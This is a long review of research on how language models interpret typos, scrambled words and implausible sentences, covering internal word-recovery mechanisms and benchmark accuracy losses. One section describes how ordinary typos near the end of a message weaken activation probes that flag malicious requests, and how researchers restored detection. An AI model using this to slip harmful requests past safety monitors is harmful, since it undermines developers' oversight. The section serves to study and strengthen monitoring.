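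Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested whether models, like people, rely more on plausibility to interpret a sentence when they have to do a second task at the same time. They inserted sums between the words of a sentence, so that it began "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". In one condition, the model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. In another, the sums were present but the model could ignore them, and in a third, the sentence contained no sums.

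Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, lost more accuracy on implausible sentences than on plausible ones when they had to do the arithmetic. The effect appeared in four of the six sentence types, and it was tiny for o3-mini and o4-mini, which both stayed close to 100%. The other four models did worse when the clutter was added, and having to solve the sums made no clear difference. In a small test on people, the results were in the same direction as for the first three models. People's accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 95% when the sentences were clean to 82% with the arithmetic, and on implausible sentences it fell from 92% to 75%. But only 14 people's data passed the screening, too few for a statistical test.

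Emura and Sugawara call the shift toward plausibility "rational inference", but acknowledge that shallow processing could also explain it. The answers give some reason to doubt that all of the models were inferring anything. A model that assumes the words in "The cocktail blended the bartender" got mixed up should say no to "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?" and yes to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Under load, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini gave both of these literally incorrect answers more often. The other four models became more likely to deny the absurd event but no more likely to affirm the sensible one, which looks more like a general reluctance to say yes to nonsense than a guess about what the writer meant.

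Emura and Sugawara dropped any sentence type on which a model scored below 80% without any clutter. For every model, this removed the type that includes "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which a single missing "to" would explain. People also did badly on this type, and it was dropped from the human data too. Newer models therefore probably still share the human tendency that ChatGPT showed in 2022, at least for this kind of sentence. None of the seven models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so the best current ones may read such sentences differently.

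Similar answers are weak evidence that a model interprets sentences the way people do. Vicuna matched the human percentages by making mistakes, and a model could also match them because it had seen many garbled sentences alongside their corrections. Changing the conditions, as Gibson and colleagues did, would give better evidence. If a model weighs errors against expectations, it should read less literally when the surrounding text is full of typos and more literally when it is full of strange but deliberate statements. The cluttered sentences come close to testing the first prediction, but their clutter is stray sums, and that kind of noise doesn't make words go missing.

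### Adjusting to a particular writer

Listeners expect some people to make more errors than others. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) propose that people keep a mental model of whoever they are talking to. Its three adjustable parts are what this kind of person is likely to say, how knowledgeable they are, and what Wu and Cai call fidelity, or how reliably their words reflect what they mean. When fidelity is low, the listener relies less on the words and more on expectations.

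Much of the evidence comes from foreign accents. People gave up the literal meaning of sentences like the candle one more often when they heard them in a strong foreign accent than in a native one. Gibson puts the difference at roughly 20%. The accent made no significant difference for sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which are two words away from making sense. So listeners made more allowance for small errors in accented speech, but not for all errors.

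Readers also learn which errors to expect. In another experiment that Wu and Cai review, some readers saw a series of sentences with swapped words, such as "in the time of nick". They were then more likely to correct "The oven cleaned the grandmother" by swapping the two nouns than readers who had seen a mixture of errors. A chatbot could similarly adjust to a user who keeps leaving out words or whose phone keeps substituting the same word.

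But adjusting for a speaker's errors can also make listeners misunderstand correct sentences. Researchers showed listeners a screen of pictures and had them click on a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa. The next instruction was to click on the ferry, which in the local accent sounds the same as "fairy". The screen had a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners clicked on the mermaid more often when the speaker was a non-native who had made mistakes earlier, because they had stopped trusting the speaker's words. A chatbot that learned to discount the wording of people who make many typos would also misread some of their correct messages, probably most often when they were writing in a second language.

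Wu and Cai's model is a theory of human conversation, and they don't test it on chatbots. Cai and colleagues have some evidence that language models adjust their expectations to the user. ChatGPT gave the American meaning of words like "bonnet" 46% of the time when the user claimed to be American, compared with 36% when the user claimed to be British. This shows an adjustment to what a person is likely to mean, but not whether a model also adjusts to how reliably the person types. Testing that would require giving the model the same ambiguous message from a careful writer and from a careless one.

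### What people are a fair standard for

Human readers are a good test of whether a message contains enough information to work out what the writer wanted. If several people read a garbled message and agree on the request, a model with the same information ought to understand it too. We should be somewhat suspicious of a confident guess by the model when the readers disagree. The readers need the same context as the model, including the earlier conversation. They should also know the subject, so it makes sense to compare the model with physicians on medical messages.

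The experiments with candles and cocktails can't provide this standard, because the researchers made the sentences implausible on purpose and there is no intended message to recover. The experiments measure only how often people abandon the literal reading, and there is no reason to want a chatbot to match that rate. A user who asks for a summary of a surreal story always needs the literal reading, while a user who has dropped a word by accident needs the chatbot to work out what they meant.

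People are a poor standard for judging whether a model notices errors, because they overlook wrong names and answer questions about sentences without realizing they have misread them. Whether a question names the wrong person is a factual matter, so researchers can score a model against the facts instead of against the average reader. A chatbot does better than most people if it is asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answers "two, though that was Noah."

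## What a misspelled word does inside a language model

A language model has no separate spelling corrector, so if a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, the same layers that process all other text must also recover the intended word. A layer is one stage of the calculation, and a small modern model has around 30 of them. Every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that each layer updates in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's activation separately.

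A model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so it can't combine all the pieces of a split word until it reaches the last piece. Researchers usually look for the recovered word there.

### How the pieces become a word

Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the activation on the last piece with the model's own vectors for whole tokens and noted the closest match. At the best layer, about halfway through the model, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they added a typo instead of just splitting the word, this fell to about 40%. When they counted a match at any layer, the figures were 93% for split words and 66% for typos.

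Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which parts of the model join the pieces of a split word. They used activation patching: they ran the model on two inputs, copied one component's output from the first run into the second, and checked how the second run changed. Llama2-7B rebuilds "poor" from "po" and "or" well, but rebuilds "error" from "err" and "or" badly. Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first one. Across about 6,400 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output from the run on the well-rebuilt word into the run on the badly rebuilt one moved the latter 53% of the way to the well-rebuilt word. The effect was only about an eighth as large for ordinary phrases like "the cat" and "a cat".

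Busigin and Pinter then used pairs of words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which share "fo". Copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the MLP output from the same layer closed 53% of the gap. So attention carries a signal about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece. They found this pattern in twelve models.

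A model can fail to put a word back together from its pieces even when every letter is correct. Llama2-7B treats "ad" plus "vanced" much like "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A typo that leaves a stray piece at the end of a word could plausibly mislead a model in the same way, but Busigin and Pinter tested only correctly spelled words.

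### Whether the model uses the recovered word

Finding a word in the model's activations shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The word could be a by-product of another calculation. A better test is to remove the word from the activations and see whether the answers get worse.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, ran this test on questions in which every character was a separate token. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the five closest matches to any character's activation. These are the results for one set of school science questions, with recovery measured at each model's best layer:

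| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Accuracy with single characters | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

The last column is a poor guide to how well a model handles typos, because Llama appears to recover more words than Qwen but loses far more accuracy. Perhaps Qwen stores words in a form that this method doesn't detect. The layer at which a word is recovered also seems to matter, since Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later.

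To test whether the models relied on the recovered words, Yang and colleagues subtracted the part of each activation that pointed toward the recovered word, from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy fell sharply if they started early and hardly changed if they started late. In Llama, removing the words after most of them had appeared made little difference, so many words were present when the model no longer relied on them. Blocking attention between a word's letters in the first five layers reduced the number of words recovered, and accuracy dropped when the blocking started early.

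This is good evidence that models rely on words they have put back together. But the split words were spelled correctly, so the evidence applies only indirectly to typos.

Splitting words may still make models perform worse on ordinary text. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs with no words split into several tokens. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so the inputs with split words may simply be harder. The paper also gives a few examples where replacing a split word with a synonym improved the answer, which is more direct evidence but only anecdotal.

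### When the letters are wrong

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested models on grade-school math problems with typos, with all the letters of a word shuffled, or with invisible characters inserted between the visible ones, which people don't do by accident. They left numerals unchanged. The typos were much heavier than ordinary ones, because every affected word had one letter deleted, another replaced, two swapped and one inserted, so "world" could become "w0adl".

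| Model | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in every word | 30% of words shuffled | Every word shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 79.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 71.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 26.5% | 0.8% |

The percentages of words exclude very short ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nine in ten problems with words scrambled as in "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", which means "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber". The models differed even more when the text contained invisible characters. With one after every visible character, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 88.5% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 10.0%.

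Shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, whereas these typos remove some and add others. People also find replaced letters harder to read than swapped ones. When Zhuo and colleagues used only one of the four edits at a time, no edit lowered accuracy by more than 40%, and deletions did the most harm. A single slip per word therefore does far less harm than the typos in the typo columns.

The study also separated the effect of wrong letters from the effect of unusual tokens. Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% of problems without typos when every character was a separate token, and 93.5% when each word was cut at a random point. Splitting the words differently barely lowered its accuracy, so most of the accuracy lost to typos must come from the wrong letters.

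Inserting one "A" after every character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, lower than when two were inserted. The tokenizer had often merged the single "A" with a neighboring letter, so the model received tokens that mixed real letters with noise. When the researchers forced every character to be its own token, inserting one "A" no longer reduced accuracy more than inserting two.

Some of these results need caution because the problems come from a public test set released in 2021, so a model may recognize a garbled problem that it saw during training. One result also contradicts the general pattern. When an irrelevant introduction was added before fully shuffled problems, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 41% to about 1%, although the introduction slightly helped when 70% of words were shuffled. Zhuo and colleagues don't discuss this drop, and it could be a mistake in the table.

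Models that reason in writing can also correct a problem's wording before solving it. Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up version of almost every problem, except at the highest typo rates. With 30% of words shuffled, it solved 76% of problems when told to rewrite them first and 69% when told not to. With typos, the instruction made no clear difference. At a typo rate of 30%, the model solved 48.7% when told to rewrite and 47.6% when told not to, and at 50% it did slightly worse when it rewrote the problem.

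Even when a model writes out the corrected word, it seems to have recovered the word internally first. When invisible characters separated the letters of "the", the model wrote "the" as a single token instead of letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues reasonably conclude that it had already recovered the word, but they didn't locate the mechanism. They also suggest that the way models encode position helps with shuffled letters, but this is untested.

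### Looking for the parts that repair typos

If particular parts of a model repair typos, switching them off should hurt its performance on misspelled text but not on clean text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* tested this with a task in which the model reads a definition, such as "a young swan", and names the word, "cygnet". The researchers chose definitions that each model got right, then added a stray letter to an important word.

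They looked first at neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. They wanted neurons that respond to typos and not just to split words, so they compared "you" plus "neg" (from "youneg") with both "young" and the correctly spelled pieces "y" plus "oung". They labelled the 0.5% of neurons with the largest extra response "typo neurons". In Gemma 2 2B, switching these off had the following effect:

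| | Clean definitions | One typo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 100% | 86% |
| Random neurons off | 98% | 87% |
| Typo neurons off | 84% | 73% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they matter at least as much for clean text as for text with typos. They probably process word forms and grammar in general, and typos require more of that processing. In the two larger Gemma models, the effect was smaller and the neurons were also not specialized for typos.

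The evidence is weaker for attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. The heads that changed most in response to typos tended to spread their attention more widely over the text. But in the two larger Gemma models, switching off these heads did less harm than switching off random ones. The study also notes that its method can't distinguish a part that repairs typos from one that typos disrupt, because both would respond strongly.

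*Word Form Matters* (2025) found that particular attention heads in Llama models consistently attend to the form of scrambled words, and that more heads do so as the scrambling gets worse. Only an intervention can show whether the models' answers depend on this attention. No one has yet found a circuit dedicated to repairing typos in these models, and the switching-off results suggest that there may not be one.

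### How far a typo moves the activations

A model can recover a word and still have quite different activations from those it would have had with the correct spelling. David and colleagues measured the difference as an angle. If x is the activation on a token in the clean message and x′ is the activation in the same place after a typo, then

cos θ = (x · x′) / (|x| |x′|)

An angle of 0° means the two activations point in the same direction, and 90° means neither has a component in the other's direction. The activations stayed about the same length, so the angle describes nearly all of the change.

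A single neighboring-key typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, at four depths in each of three small models from different companies. A 50° rotation moves the activation by about 85% of its own length. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

We should expect some rotation even from one wrong letter, because the typo gave the model a different token. Replacing "big" with "large" would also rotate the activation, and comparing the two rotations would show how much of the 50° is specific to typos.

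David and colleagues give a baseline of 34.6°, the typical angle between two different prompts, but comparing it with the angle for a typo is misleading because the two are measured at different places in the input. The baseline is measured at a marker that follows every user message. The marker is always the same token, which probably makes different prompts look more alike there than they would in the middle of a sentence. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a Zenity Labs blog post on the same work, uses this comparison to argue that a typo changes the activation more than switching to an unrelated prompt does.

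A fair comparison measures both at the end marker. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Change to the message | Tokens before the end marker | Rotation at the end marker | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 14% |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% |
| Question mark to period | 1 | 7.9° | 23% |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 76% |
| A different prompt | | 34.6° | 100% |

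Most typos in a long message therefore barely move the final activation, but an error just before the end can move it a lot. In the short question about the capital of "Crance", the typo rotated the final activation by 44.2°, but Llama still answered "Paris".

The fading doesn't prove that the model has repaired the typo. Later tokens have their own content, which would dilute the effect of any changed word, and the model can still use the misspelled word through attention. The effects of the two punctuation changes also faded at similar relative rates, though one was more than twice as large at the start. The fading therefore looks more like an effect of distance than of the model repairing each error.

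The measurements at the typo itself include only errors that left the number of tokens unchanged. This excludes many typos that split a word into several tokens, which are hard to measure because they shift every later token by one or more places.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) included such typos in *How Perturbations Propagate*, a layer-by-layer study of GPT-2. They compared six kinds of noise using a score for how similar two sets of activations are. Typos and random character changes gave the lowest similarity. But the score compares tokens by position, so once a word splits into more tokens, it compares activations for different parts of the sentence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix this misalignment with real changes in the model's activations.

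The amounts of noise also differ. At the 5% setting, each character has a 5% chance of changing, which would affect about 23% of five-letter words, while the synonym condition replaces only about 5% of words. Chan and colleagues also tested which attention heads could undo the damage, but only with whole tokens replaced or shuffled, because the method only works when both versions of the text have the same number of tokens. Their results therefore don't identify heads that repair typos.

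### Why probes miss requests that the model understands

The rotation matters because some developers monitor models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. David and colleagues trained one on about 168,000 messages from 29 datasets to flag malicious requests. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a single activation, the one at the end marker, and flags the message if the sum is above a threshold.

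They then added a mix of ordinary errors to the test messages: a typo in the last word, another typo earlier on, a misplaced capital, and changes to the final punctuation. Not every message had room for every error, and the average was 3.3 edits per message. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless messages caused a false alarm, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious requests without the errors and 85.4% with them.

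This barely shows in a common summary statistic, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious message above a random harmless one, which fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%. Most malicious messages still scored higher than most harmless ones, but more malicious messages fell below the strict threshold needed to keep false alarms rare. Resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the 85.4% figure already reflects a new threshold.

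A more powerful classifier using the same activation did no better, losing 12.5 points. Averaging the last 16 activations reduced the loss to 0.9 points, so the main weakness was relying on one activation right next to several of the errors. But with a typo in every second word, one probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, more than twice as much as the simple probe.

David and colleagues' best remedy is to add a fixed 30-token passage after the message, asking the model to reflect on the message, and read the probe at the end of that passage. The system then discards the passage so that it doesn't affect the model's answer. With a probe retrained for this position, detection was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with errors. Training the original probe on messages with typos helped less, giving 93.8% on messages with errors.

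These results come from one layer of one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers designed the mix of errors themselves and don't claim it matches what users type. Several of the errors fall at the end of the message, where they affect this probe most.

Unfamiliar data hurt the probe's performance far more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out one dataset at a time and trained on the rest, the original probe's accuracy fell from above 99% to 77.5%, even before they added typos. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both harmless and malicious messages, it caught only 38.9% of malicious ones at the 1% false-alarm rate. The added passage still raised this to 47.2%, but it no longer reduced the harm from typos, which lowered the detection rate by 4.5 points with the passage and 3.5 without it.

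### Using the typo signal to trigger more reasoning

Typos can interfere with a probe for malicious requests, but a probe can also detect the typos themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied Korean, in which each written block is a syllable made of two or more letters called jamo. A typist enters the letters one at a time, so a slip can turn 감 ("gam") into 가 ("ga"), another valid syllable, or leave loose letters that don't form a syllable.

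The researchers first tested whether typos have their own effect on a model's activations or just produce the same state as when the model gets a question wrong. They calculated one direction in the activations that separates typo-free questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and another that points toward questions with typos. Typos shifted the activations along the second direction even when the model answered correctly, so the effect isn't just a sign of failure.

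In their more convincing test, they trained a probe on three kinds of letter error and tested it on a fourth, using different questions. Across four models with 2.4 to about 8 billion parameters, the probe scored a question with typos above a clean one 91% to 94% of the time on average. Swapped letters, which break up the syllable, were the easiest to detect. Dropped final letters were the hardest, probably because they leave a valid syllable, much as a real-word error leaves a valid word.

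Lee and Lee then used the probe to decide when a model should reason step by step before answering. For A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model, the results on multiple-choice exam questions were:

| | Clean questions | With substituted letters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Reason only if the probe detects a typo | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Always reason | 57.1% | 52.5% |

Across the four models, selective reasoning produced about 37% less text than reasoning every time. Much of that reduction comes from skipping reasoning on clean questions, which it would also have helped. Reasoning helped this model slightly more on clean questions than on those with typos, so it helps generally and doesn't specifically repair misspellings.

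Simpler remedies did little good. Running the text through a Korean grammar corrector beforehand lowered accuracy on substituted letters in all four models. Warning the models about possible typos changed accuracy on exam questions with errors by at most 1.2 points, but it lowered one model's accuracy, that of Qwen3-4B, by 14 to 18 points on math problems with errors. So the probe shows that the models contain information about typos that an outside program can use, but not that the models use it themselves.

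Lee and Lee tested whether the probe chose the right questions for extra reasoning by comparing it with choosing the same number at random. They used only questions that all four models answered correctly without typos. With errors in 25% of syllables, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.3 points higher with the probe's choices than with random ones. With errors in 5% of syllables, or roughly one wrong keystroke in fifty, the advantage was at most 0.3 points. In that setting, the closest to ordinary typing, the typo signal was of almost no practical use for choosing which questions needed more reasoning.

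## How far typos lower accuracy

Typos lower the accuracy of nearly every language model tested, but estimates of the drop range from less than one percentage point to more than 25. Much of this variation comes from differences in the models, the tasks and the number of typos. At a typo rate of 10%, which is close to ordinary phone typing, most models lose roughly one to three percentage points on exam-style questions.

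### Results on older systems

Some of the earliest evidence that typos lower accuracy came from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added errors to transcripts of talks and had three systems translate them into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On German, a system called Nematus scored 34.2 without errors and 0.6 with one neighboring-key typo in every word. Belinkov and Bisk also tested mistakes that people had really made. These were available for only about 40% of the German words, but they still lowered the score to 10.7.

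Spell-checking the text first recovered only part of the loss. Mistakes people had actually made lowered Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting a spell-checker's first suggestions raised it to 25.0. On Czech, spell-checking made the translations slightly worse. Training on typos helped mainly with the kind of typo in the training data. After training on keyboard slips, a simple French translation model improved from 4.3 to 29.8 on text with keyboard slips, but it barely improved on real mistakes.

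Later models coped much better, although nobody seems to have set out to make them do so. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words in a text and fitted a straight line to the decline in translation quality. The slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. For English to French, on a different quality score called COMET, the results were:

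| System | Clean score | Loss with swapped letters | Loss with neighboring keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (older, one language pair) | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| TowerInstruct-7B (language model) | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (language model) | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

The systems scored nearly the same on clean text, so those scores didn't predict how differently they would handle errors. Assuming the same linear relationship, GPT-3.5 would lose less than one point with neighboring-key typos in 10% of the words. It did much worse on Korean-to-English translation, where swapped letters lowered its score by 20.9 points. Size can't fully explain robustness. Of two multilingual systems with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, one was nearly as fragile as OPUS, while the other did about as well as a version of itself more than twice the size.

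Early benchmarks for errors in prompts found larger drops in accuracy, partly because they looked for bad cases. *PromptRobust* (2023), for example, used adversarial methods, which search for changes that make a model fail. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites it for drops of roughly 20% to 33% from minor changes such as typos. Those figures may be a fair estimate of the harm a badly placed error can do, but the average typo should do less because people don't choose where their typos fall.

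### Realistic typos in twelve languages

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test of ordinary typos. Their typo generator, MulTypo, imitates people typing on physical keyboards. It selects words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. It never changes a word's first letter and favors letters near the end. It inserts a letter 15.25% of the time, and deletes, replaces, or swaps letters 28.25% of the time each. Replacement letters come from the next key to the left or right, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would normally use different hands for them.

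At least 15 people per language judged whether the sentences with typos looked natural. They found MulTypo's typos more natural than random ones in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic, random typos did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. In every language, sentences looked less natural as the typo rate rose, which is another reason to give the 10% results the most weight.

MulTypo doesn't model phone typing, where replacements make up about twice as large a share of errors. It doesn't model autocorrect either, so it produces real-word errors only by chance.

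Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and half had further training to follow instructions. The tasks were reading comprehension, exam questions, school math, translation, and inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers added typos to the questions and passages but left the task instructions and numbers unchanged.

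The paper gives the losses of the instruction-tuned models at a 10% typo rate as percentages of their clean scores. Converting them to points changes the picture:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

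Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust. Larger Gemma and OLMo models did lose a smaller share of their typo-free scores, but larger Qwen models did not. The largest Gemma model lost about as many points as the smallest, and its relative loss was lower mainly because its typo-free score was about 61 instead of 24. However, small models have fewer points to lose, since many of their correct multiple-choice answers are lucky guesses, which typos don't affect. These averages therefore don't show whether size itself makes a model more robust.

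The contrast between tasks is clearer. Qwen's inference scores hardly changed at a 10% typo rate, while the instruction-tuned Gemma models' accuracy on school math fell from about 48% to 33% at a 40% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues think typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than simple classification. That is plausible, because one misread word can spoil an entire solution, but the design of the tests probably exaggerates the contrast. Random guessing gets a third of the inference questions right and almost none of the math problems. The models also had only 200 tokens for each math solution, so they could have run out of room if they wrote longer solutions to the garbled problems.

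Languages differed too, as these changes at a 10% typo rate show:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

The results suggest that Gemma and Qwen handle typos better in German and French than in Hindi and Bengali, probably because they were trained on far more German and French text. That conclusion is safer than the paper's claim that English is consistently among the most robust languages, because Qwen lost less accuracy in German, French and Russian than in English. OLMo was trained mostly on English, and its Bengali scores were so low to begin with that they couldn't fall much. Gemma's small improvement on English is probably chance, and differences of a point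 or two elsewhere in the table could be as well.

Instruction tuning raised scores on text with and without typos, but typos often lowered scores as much as they had before tuning. Adding more worked examples to the prompt also left the gap between scores with and without typos nearly unchanged.

At high rates, random typos lowered accuracy much more than realistic ones. With typos in 70% of words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 38.8% on math with realistic typos from MulTypo and 12.0% with random ones. At 10%, the scores were 53.8% and 46.9%. This may be partly because models have probably seen many realistic typos in training and few random ones. Random typos could also have lowered scores by changing numbers in the problems, if they altered digits. In both cases, tests with random typos are likely to overstate the harm from ordinary typing.

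### Losses on exam questions

Several studies use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, so their results are roughly comparable. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. With typos in 10% of words, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.8 points, with an average of 1.6. With typos in half of the words, it fell by an average of 6.1 points. These are net losses, so considerably more individual answers could have changed.

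Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost the most accuracy, falling from 68.7% to 58.1% when half of the words contained typos. Kodavali and Singh suspect the cause is its training, which relied heavily on artificial and carefully filtered text with few errors. They didn't test this, but it fits the idea that models learn to handle typos by seeing them in training.

The study also compared ordinary typos with doubled letters ("yyear") and missing letters, and doubled letters did the least harm. In all 12 models, doubling a letter in half of the words did less harm than putting ordinary typos in 30% of them. Peters and Martins found the same in translation, where doubled letters lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 1.3 points even when they affected every word of the English text. A doubled letter leaves all of the word's original letters in order.

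Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used MulTypo on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their MMLU scores were:

| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
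| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 54.0% | 50.1% |

Llama's loss of 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate looks like an error. Its clean score is identical to Qwen's, and when the questions were in second-language English, the same typos lowered Llama's score by only about one point. A clean score about ten points too high would explain both oddities. The other three models lost 0.6 to 2.0 points at the 10% typo rate, much like those in *LANTERN*.

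The study's main aim was to combine typos with the phrasing of people who are still learning English. An automatic system rewrote each question as a beginner might write it, with one version for each of eight native languages. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, this phrasing alone lowered accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, typos in 70% of words lowered it by 4.9, and both together lowered it by 19.7, close to the sum of 20.2. The paper's table of scores doesn't support its claim that the combined loss for this model was much smaller than the sum.

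We should be careful about concluding that second-language phrasing is worse than typos. All the rewritten questions used beginner-level English, and simplifying a university exam question that far may remove information needed to answer it. If so, even someone who understood the wording perfectly would lose points. It would help to know how well people answer the rewritten questions.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a result that is much harder to fit with the others. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a similar test fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in only 5% of words, and then to 68.8% with typos in 75%. The first 5% lowered accuracy more than the next 70%, whereas accuracy in the other studies declines much more gradually. We would expect a sudden drop followed by a slow decline if the clean and noisy tests also differed in some other way, such as the format of the prompt.

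### Why the type of task matters

The same model can lose almost nothing on one task and a third of its score on another. With typos in 70% of words, the models tested by Liu and colleagues lost this many points on three tests:

| Model | MMLU exam questions | IFEval exact instructions | AlpacaFarm general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9 | 25.5 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.3 | 19.2 | 8.1 |
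| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 |

IFEval prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or giving two responses separated by six asterisks. A model that misreads one such requirement fails, however good its answer is otherwise. On AlpacaFarm, another language model chooses between the answer and a reference answer, so a minor misreading may not matter. Typos lowered GPT-5.2's IFEval score more than those of the weaker models, but it also had the highest score without typos and so had further to fall.

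Some of the drop in IFEval accuracy may not reflect misunderstanding. If a typo is in a word the answer must contain, a model that copies the word as typed will fail the check, even though it did what the prompt literally asked.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) seems at first to contradict MulTypo. The researchers built WikiTypo, a collection of real typos from Wikipedia's edit history, using pairs of words that differ by one letter. They tested nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, after training each one on the tasks. With errors in roughly one word in ten, the models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average. Scores fell more on inference, by about 5 points, than on most other tasks, and more in English than in other languages. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on both counts.

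Training on the task is probably a better explanation than the source of the typos. The source made little difference when Zhao and colleagues put both kinds of typos into the same inference questions at a 10% rate: their Gemma model scored 57.7% with the Wikipedia errors and 55.8% with MulTypo's. The largest model in the WikiTypo study got 91.3% of the clean English inference questions right, so its score had much further to fall than that of a model scoring under 60%. English also tended to have the highest clean scores, and more of its words contained errors than in most other languages.

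Wikipedia edits can also change what a sentence means. An editor who changes "now" to "not" may be correcting a fact or a typo, and a program that looks only for one-letter differences would collect both kinds of edit. Inference questions often depend on a single word, so such a substitution could change the correct answer, and the researchers would mark a model wrong for reading the sentence accurately.

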